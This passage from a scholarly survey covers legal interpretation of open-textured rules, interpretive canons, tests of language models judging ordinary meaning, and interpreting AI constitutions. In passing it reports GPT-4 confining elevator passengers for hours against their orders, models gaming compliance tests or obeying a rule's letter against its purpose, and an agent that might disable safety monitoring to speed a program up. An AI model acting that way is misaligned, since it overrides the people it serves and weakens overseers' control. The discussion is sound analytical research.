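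Two arguments with incompatible conclusions rebut each other. If neither is stronger, the system builds alternative sets of arguments, called preferred extensions. Each set is as large as possible while containing no conflicts and answering every attack on its members. A conclusion is defensible if at least one of these sets supports it, and justified if all of them do, even through different arguments.

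Suppose John lost 100 euros through an unfair dismissal and suffered no distress. On one reading, "loss" means financial loss, and on the other it means financial or emotional loss. John has a loss of 100 euros on both readings, so that conclusion is justified even though the meaning of "loss" remains open. This resembles Gordon's idea that a case is clear when all known interpretations agree. If John had also claimed for distress, the system would have had to choose between the readings.

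Priorities make that choice. Robert Alexy and Ralf Dreier had reported, for example, that ordinary meaning outranks technical meaning in criminal law. In the formal system this is another defeasible rule, whose conclusion is that one argument is stronger than another:

*E* in *D* concerns criminal law ⇒ OL(*E*, *D*, *M*₁) ≻ TL(*E*, *D*, *M*₂)

OL and TL are the ordinary-language and technical-language canons, and ≻ means "has priority over". With this rule added, the technical reading of a criminal statute can no longer defeat the ordinary one, and only one preferred extension remains. Because the priority is itself the conclusion of an argument, an opponent can challenge it. Italy's Court of Cassation also argued for a priority when it extended "loss" in the Civil Code, which it had traditionally read as financial loss, to include damage to health. It reasoned that the argument for the broader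 reading should win because it served a constitutional value.

Antonino Rotolo, Guido Governatori and Sartor (2015) had already represented the canons as defeasible rules in a logic with priorities. In both models, canons hold by default and rankings settle conflicts. Walton and colleagues put more weight on the dialogue between the parties, specifically who has to answer a critical question and when asking one is enough to shift the burden of proof. Their 2016 model also changed the conclusion of an interpretive argument from an obligation to adopt a reading, as in an earlier paper with Sartor, to a claim that the reading is the best one. By 2021, Walton, Macagno and Sartor had extended the approach with ideas from pragmatics, the study of how context affects what a speaker means, and applied it to many more court decisions.

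### Llewellyn's opposed canons

Karl Llewellyn, an American legal realist, argued in 1950 that almost every canon has an opposing one, so something other than the canons must explain courts' decisions. He listed 28 such pairs, using the fencing terms "thrust" and "parry" for the opposing canons. In one pair, courts must follow plain language, unless the result would be absurd or would defeat the statute's purpose. In another, they must give effect to every word, but may disregard words that the legislature inserted by mistake. In a third, mentioning one thing excludes others, but a list may contain only examples. The criticism continues, and *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider some canons malleable enough to support any outcome.

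Defeasible logic resolves some of the apparent contradictions in Llewellyn's pairs of canons. Many of the pairs consist of a rule and its exception, which contradict each other only if the rule is supposed to hold without exception. A program can follow a statute's plain language by default and depart from it when someone shows that the result would be absurd. But "absurd" is as open-textured as "vehicle", so the parties will disagree about whether the exception applies.

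When two canons conflict, ranking one above the other answers Llewellyn's objection only if courts accepted that ranking before the dispute arose. In the other case study in Walton and colleagues, they had not. British law entitled students to a grant if they had been "ordinarily resident" in the country for three years. The Court of Appeal held that years spent there only for study did not count, because immigration law treated such students as having limited permission to stay. The House of Lords unanimously reversed, relying on the ordinary meaning of the words and on the absence of any such restriction in the education statute. Both courts could have used either canon, but they disagreed about which mattered more, and a diagram of their arguments does not show which court was right.

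In *A Hybrid Model of Argument Concerning Preferences Between Statutory Interpretation Canons*, Araszkiewicz (2022) accepts that courts often have no fixed ranking of canons to apply. The traditional default of putting linguistic canons first now seems obsolete in many jurisdictions, especially for laws that implement European Union rules. Araszkiewicz therefore derives priorities from past cases, using factors like those in CATO. Eight factors favour linguistic canons, for instance that the provision imposes a sanction or restricts individual liberty. Nine favour purposive canons, for instance that the provision grants rights or concerns a constitutional value.

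In an invented example, a village bans dogs from public buildings, and a court relies on the ban's purpose to exempt assistance dogs. A neighbouring town bans "animals dangerous to children, including dogs and cats" from a playground. Araszkiewicz cites the earlier case for preferring purpose again, which extends the ban to harmless pets. A pet owner could reply that the first court used purpose to narrow a ban, while using it in the playground case would widen one. The model allows for this reply, since a party can distinguish a precedent about canons like any other precedent. It also treats a precedent as relevant if it shares a single factor with the new case, so both sides will usually have a precedent to cite.

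*Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (Araszkiewicz 2024) proposes a standard record for each court decision. The record includes the winning reading of the statute, the rejected readings, the canons behind them and the court's rule for ranking those canons. In one Polish tax case, the rejected reading of "incurring the cost" had linguistic support. The court held that interpreters must not stop at the language, and it ruled for the taxpayer on systemic, historical and purposive grounds.

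Araszkiewicz then compared the ranking rules in five decisions. One court did not allow linguistic interpretation in isolation from purpose, while another treated the other methods as subsidiary to language. One of the five rules applied only to exceptional provisions. The other four were meant to apply generally and appeared incompatible, so lawyers could use even these few decisions to argue for opposite results. Five cases cannot show how common such conflicts are, but they do show that rules for ranking canons can conflict, as Llewellyn's paired canons do. Priorities settle conflicts between canons where courts agree on the ranking. Elsewhere the dispute becomes one about the ranking itself, although a court that states its ranking openly gives later litigants a definite rule to challenge.

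### Language models and ordinary meaning

The ordinary-meaning scheme depends on a factual premise about how people understand a word. Judges usually support it with intuition and dictionaries, and occasionally with surveys or large collections of text. In a 2024 case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", the American judge Kevin Newsom also consulted ChatGPT on the word's meaning, reasoning that language models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing.

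*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that reasoning on 138 invented insurance disputes. Each dispute gave a policy definition and a loss, and asked whether the policy covered the loss under the ordinary meaning of a key word. More than 1,300 American native speakers of English had already judged the same disputes, about 30 per dispute. The researchers put every dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed that the person was *not* covered.

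The models were GPT-4, GPT-2-medium, eight versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two of OLMo 2, two of Gemma and one of Ministral. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only 9 produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. Three of the smaller models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the basic yes-or-no question. When the wording changed from "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered", the largest Llama models' share of "covered" judgments shifted by about 45 percentage points.

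The figure of 9 in 2,070 understates the consistency of GPT-4, the best model, which gave the same judgment under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, but the survey did not put all nine to its participants, so there is no human score for comparison. Even when the researchers set aside the four most troublesome wordings, the remaining five produced the same judgment in only a third of cases across the models.

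GPT-4's agreement with people was moderate at best. On the basic question, its probabilities accounted for 60 percent of the variation in how many people said "covered". With a cut-off chosen using the human answers, the probabilities matched the majority view in 83 percent of disputes, while always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61 percent. In one dispute, a policy insured against "escape of water" and a sculptor's bathtub leaked paint. GPT-4 gave coverage a high probability, but only 17 percent of people said it was covered.

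All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers took the models' judgments from the first word of each answer, so the models could not reason before answering. In April 2026, Schneider and Anastasopoulos wrote that state-of-the-art commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones and correlate to some degree with human judgments, but can still give an implausible answer when forced to say yes or no. They drew partly on newer work by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, who found that "reasoning" models are more robust but can diverge from human consensus.

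A fair test also needs a comparison with what judges do now, which *Traditional and Computational Canons* provides using materials from real cases. Flagship models were no better or worse than judges who invoked canons and dictionaries at predicting how people would read a text. If judges make as many errors, an error rate of one in six may be less damning than Purushothama and colleagues suggest. But a litigant can try one wording after another until a model gives the desired answer, much as Llewellyn's lawyer picks a canon. In the terms of the schemes, an opponent undercuts an argument from a model's answer by showing that a trivial rewording reverses that answer.

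Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, warn that a model may settle on one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people and procedures that normally argue the question out. Better accuracy would not remove this problem. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested settling ordinary meaning by polling a hundred ordinary speakers. If they split 55 to 45, the poll would show that the word's meaning is unsettled, but a model's "yes" would hide that disagreement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) offers indirect evidence that this happens. On 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, typical model answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less than people's answers.

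Schneider and Anastasopoulos see more promise in asking a model for arguments on both sides and having a judge evaluate them. This would help with the first critical question by suggesting rival readings that a lawyer had missed. Letting the model evaluate the arguments too looks riskier. In *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026), 19 models, including reasoning models, labelled fewer than 70 percent of constitutional-reasoning items correctly, and logically irrelevant features heavily influenced their answers. Researchers have nonetheless begun to instruct AI judges to use interpretive strategies, as in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where the judges interpret rules for AI systems.

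## Interpreting the rules written for AI systems

Developers write rules and principles in ordinary language to train and guide language models. Documents of this kind are AI constitutions in the general sense, and they include Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec for ChatGPT. Like laws, these rules have applications that nobody has settled. In an unsettled case, what the model does depends on how it reads the rule, or on how another model read the rule during training.

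In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model's interpretation of written principles affects training. A model drafts answers to harmful requests, a copy of it criticizes each draft in light of a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the draft. Developers train a new model on the revisions. That model then produces pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the answer in each pair that better follows a principle. Those choices become the reward for further training. If the judge interprets "harm" as physical injury in one comparison and includes hurt feelings in the next, both interpretations affect the reward.

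In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025), Luxi He, Nimra Nadeem and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story they gave GPT-4, in which the model operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders that don't conflict with the First. An earlier passenger has said that the city is under lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple gets in, apparently unaware, and insists on going to the lobby.

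GPT-4 closed the doors and stayed put. It described confinement as a possible harm but ranked infection as worse. It did not change its decision when told that eight hours had passed and that the couple had been shouting for help. After sixteen hours, with one passenger crying, it still kept the doors shut and suggested alerting the building's management. He and colleagues write that the model eventually released the couple, but the transcript they print ends before that.

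One conversation with an old model does not show how often this happens, but it does show a case the First Law does not settle. Infection and imprisonment are both harms, and the First Law does not rank them, which is an example of what Hart called indeterminacy of aim.

### Five judges and fifty-six rules

To measure the problem, He and colleagues took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. They drew 5,000 random conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and asked five open models to judge whether the response in each conversation complied with a given rule. The models, two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama, had 27 to 70 billion parameters and answered yes or no without explanation. The researchers tested all 56 rules on a subset of 1,000 conversations, then used the full 5,000 for the rules they chose to study closely.

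Their measure of disagreement is the Shannon entropy of the verdicts. If *p* is the share of judges who say that a response complies, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

When all five judges agree, *p* is 1 or 0 and the entropy is 0. When they split 3–2, *p* is 0.6 or 0.4, and the entropy is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or about 0.97. A 4–1 split gives an entropy of 0.72. Entropy depends only on how evenly the judges divide, so it is the same whether three say yes or three say no.

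For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. This rate exceeded 85 percent for two rules. One requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination (94 percent), and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit (86 percent). Their average entropies were 0.81 and 0.75, which implies that the judges split 3–2 in about half of all conversations for each.

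That is a lot of disagreement for randomly chosen conversations, which should be less contested than the disputes that reach a court. But much of it may have little to do with the meaning of "equality". If a response explains a spreadsheet formula, a literal judge fails it because it has not clearly recognized a right to equality, while another judge passes it because nothing in it violates the rule. He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies to a situation. Their paraphrasing probably made this worse, because Anthropic's original rules were for choosing which of two responses did better on some score, whereas the paraphrased rules require every response to meet the standard.

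The researchers also tested whether the judges favoured narrow or broad readings of the rules. They gave each judge a narrow instruction, to apply a rule's plain words, and a broad one, to serve its purpose. When the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict matched the one the judge gave without any instruction. All five judges favoured the broad reading on average, but most favoured the narrow reading on some rules, such as one against offending non-Western cultural traditions. If a developer doesn't specify a method of interpretation, the judge therefore uses a default that varies with the model and the rule.

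### Canons as prompts

The first remedy leaves the rule unchanged and tells the judges how to read it. He et al. wrote twelve instructions based on interpretive canons, including the narrow and broad ones, and gave all five judges the same single instruction each time. They tested this on the five rules with the most disagreement.

| The response must | Entropy with no canon | Lowest with a canon | Highest with a canon |
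|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (what is not listed is excluded) | 0.79 (narrow reading) |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (every word adds meaning) | 0.71 (three canons) |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (what is not listed is excluded) | 0.67 (do not stretch to omitted cases) |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (harmonize the parts; broad reading) | 0.55 (what is not listed is excluded) |
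| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonize the parts) | 0.57 (same word, same meaning) |

Adding a canon to the prompt mostly helped. In 57 of the 60 combinations of rule and canon, average entropy was no higher than without a canon, and the three increases were small. But the choice of canon matters. The canon that anything not listed is excluded worked best for two rules and worst for another.

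Averages also hide the fact that a canon can remove some disagreements and introduce others. He and colleagues therefore took the disagreement each canon removed and subtracted the disagreement it introduced where the judges had been unanimous. By that measure, only one of the twelve canons helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Allowing fewer methods of interpretation can also increase entropy, which He and colleagues had expected to be impossible. If ten methods lead to yes and two lead to no, the entropy is 0.65, but keeping only one method from each side raises it to 1.

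### Rewriting the rules

The second remedy changes the rule, much as an agency clarifies a vague statute. Here a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, served as twelve interpreters, each prompted with one of the twelve canons. A smaller model proposed new wordings for the five rules on which the interpreters disagreed most.

The researchers tried two ways of producing the wordings. In one, they showed the smaller model three contested conversations, had it write ten revisions per round, and kept the revision with the lowest entropy. In the other, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, with four-fifths of the reward based on agreement among the interpreters and one-fifth on staying close to the original text.

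The best revisions nearly eliminated disagreement. Across the 5,000 conversations, entropy for the five rules fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule only prohibits a response that would "promote or condone" them, so the spreadsheet answer now clearly passes. The revision also changes the substance of the rule, because a response no longer has to speak out against these things, although most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

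Other revisions failed more obviously. The first method turned "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety and teaches positive behavior. Interpreters can easily agree on whether an answer contains a rhyme. However, the seven reviewers found that only one of that method's five revisions preserved the original meaning, compared with all five from a model trained with reinforcement learning on the whole set of rules. The evidence for that model is limited, because the interpreters that supplied its reward also scored the results. The five-model panel did not judge the revised rules.

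### Whether agreement shows a correct reading

The song shows that judges can agree for a bad reason. He and colleagues concede that greater consistency does not guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended. They still treat entropy as an approximation of how ambiguous a rule is, but their own data give reason to doubt this, because a rule's entropy also depends partly on the interpreters. The five models disagreed more about the equality rule than about any other. Yet when the researchers gave one model the twelve canons, it produced less disagreement on that rule than on any of the other 55. The five models disagreed about the torture rule in only 24 percent of conversations, but only two rules produced more disagreement among the twelve canons.

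Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who warned against letting a model settle a contested meaning, object to the aim itself. They would be more worried if every judge had agreed about humanity's benefit, because the shared reading would then look like the only correct one. They cite a case in which researchers asked models for "unbiased" answers and the models consistently ignored differences between groups, although some plausible conceptions of fairness require considering them.

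This is a good argument against treating agreement as proof, but a weaker one for tolerating inconsistency. If a model reads "harm" one way for one user and another way for the next, the two users get different treatment for no stated reason, and neither gets a debate about what harm means. That alone makes consistency worth having, provided that somebody has chosen the reading openly. A developer could also use entropy the way Gardner used conflicting examples, to flag a question as hard and send it to people. The developer would need to compare the models' verdicts with human verdicts on the same responses, since five models can disagree because one of them has made a mistake. The study did not make this comparison.

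### Principles and precedents

Rewriting a rule assumes that a better rule is the way to guide a model. Legal theorists have long argued about whether rules or cases do more to guide decisions, and Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, finds the same division among methods for aligning AI with human values. Caputo pairs Constitutional AI with Dworkin, and case-based alignment with the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

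Dworkin's judge starts with several possible readings of the law, discards those that fit past decisions badly, and picks from the rest the one that shows the law in its best moral light. On Caputo's account, Constitutional AI has a similar structure, in which training data leave many continuations plausible and general principles select among them. The comparison is weakest at the first step, because past decisions have authority over Dworkin's judge, whereas a model's training text is whatever people happened to write, and the model follows its patterns because they are common.

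General principles also leave the reader to supply most of their meaning. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic replaced a detailed constitution with roughly one principle, to do what is good for humanity. The resulting model recognized harmful responses better than one trained on human feedback, but it had to infer what "good for humanity" meant from its training data. The researchers also found that specific principles gave them finer control.

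Sunstein holds that lawyers reason mainly by analogy from particular cases, using low-level principles. People who disagree about justice can often agree on how a case should come out, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Researchers at the University of Washington have applied this idea to AI by building a repository of cases. Caputo, who has since begun working with them, describes the procedure:

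1. The researchers collect seed cases, for instance from an online forum for legal advice. One asks for a legal strategy for a mobile game company.
2. They write several possible AI responses to each case, from a warning that the request breaks content policy to a specific answer with facts.
3. Legal experts say which response they prefer and what would change their minds, such as learning that many of the game's users were minors. These answers supply the "key dimensions".
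4. A language model varies each seed case along those dimensions, for example by changing somebody's age.
5. Members of the public judge whether the new cases belong in the set and how good the AI's responses to them are.

A model facing a new request would look for the pattern in similar cases and extend it. The advantage is that a developer can see what "fair" has meant in many concrete situations. But any two cases are alike in countless ways, so the model needs a way to identify the similarities that matter. Sunstein raised this objection himself, and later agreed with Dworkin that analogies need principles behind them. In the repository, the experts' dimensions determine which similarities matter, so the method depends on the experts having thought of the right dimensions, just as HYPO depended on its programmers.

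Caputo concludes that rules and cases depend on each other and recommends that people respond to both, which is close to the reasoning behind CABARET. When Caputo wrote, nobody had trained a language model on such a repository, so there was no evidence about whether it makes a model's conduct more predictable.

### Legal alignment and its open questions

Caputo is also a lead author of a broader survey, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), first released in January. It uses "legal alignment" for three projects: designing AI systems to comply with the law, adapting legal methods of interpretation to guide their decisions, and borrowing legal structures such as the duties an agent owes a principal. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues propose legal alignment as a minimum standard for safe conduct that would supplement other methods. Their main argument is legitimacy,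 since laws in a democracy come out of a public process, while companies write the rules for their models largely in private.

The second project concerns open texture. Suppose an assistant's instructions include "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out from public information who runs anonymous accounts. Kolt and colleagues think the assistant should consult similar past cases and consider the instruction's purpose. They propose testing whether models do this and training them on examples of legal reasoning. The experimental support they cite for canons as a remedy is the study by He and colleagues. Two of its authors also co-wrote the survey, so the two works are not independent support for the idea.

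In their survey, Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that several problems remain unsolved. Law is ambiguous and contested, and its methods offer only partial solutions. It does not address many moral questions, and some laws are unjust. A model might obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, or obey too rigidly, like an autonomous vehicle that stays within the speed limit even in a medical emergency. Developers might train models to pass tests of legal compliance without making them more law-abiding. Kolt and colleagues also ask what happens to the legitimacy of law if AI systems help to write it.

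Developers have begun to address conflicts between their own rules. According to Kolt and colleagues, Claude's original constitution gave little guidance on such conflicts, and the revised version of 2026 tries to correct this. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". A ranking helps when two instructions clearly conflict, but it does not settle how broadly to interpret either one. The survey finds little guidance on scope, with only a few short scenarios to explain a principle such as "uphold fairness". Misjudging an instruction's scope could have serious effects. For example, an agent told to make a program run faster might take that as permission to switch off the safety monitoring that slows it down.

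### Where models differ from courts

An employee who misread an instruction that badly could expect a supervisor, and perhaps eventually a court, to point out the mistake. Courts manage open texture through institutions as much as through canons. The losing side can appeal, and a higher court's reading then binds the courts below. Judges publish reasons that others can criticize. They can also decide a case narrowly or decline to hear it, leaving a contested question open. A model usually has to act on a request when it receives it, although it can ask the user what an instruction means, as the law sometimes requires human agents to do.

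Models can also produce written reasons for developers to read, but Kolt and colleagues warn that these are often an unreliable guide to why a model gave its answer. One conversation does not set a precedent for the next. The nearest equivalent to precedent is training, in which thousands of small verdicts by a judge model shape the final system. Unlike a law report, the finished model contains no list of those verdicts for anyone to consult or overrule.

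Constitutional AI also differs from adjudication in that the model is trained on the rules it will apply, while a statute exists independently of a judge's education. If the judge model misreads a principle, the trained model can learn the misreading, and a similar model checking it later may well approve it. Training does let a developer test a new wording on thousands of cases before adopting it, which no legislature can do. But the developer then acts as legislature, court and enforcer, and a user who disputes a reading has nobody independent to appeal to. Disclosure and outside testing, both of which Kolt and colleagues recommend, would reduce that problem even if models became no better at interpreting rules.

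Most of this work draws directly on legal theory rather than on AI and Law research. The references in He and colleagues include Hart and a well-known treatise on canons but no AI and Law systems, and Caputo bases the comparison on Hart, Dworkin and Sunstein. Kolt and colleagues do cite Gardner, Rissland and Bench-Capon, mainly as examples of earlier attempts to computerize law by formalizing it, and they list computational models of legal argument among the techniques worth trying.

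The omission limits the canon experiment in practice. Every judge received one canon at a time, so no judge had to decide what to do when plain wording and purpose conflicted. Walton and colleagues built their model for such conflicts, with priorities between canons that an opponent can challenge. An experiment that gave the judges conflicting canons and a stated priority between them would come closer to what courts do.
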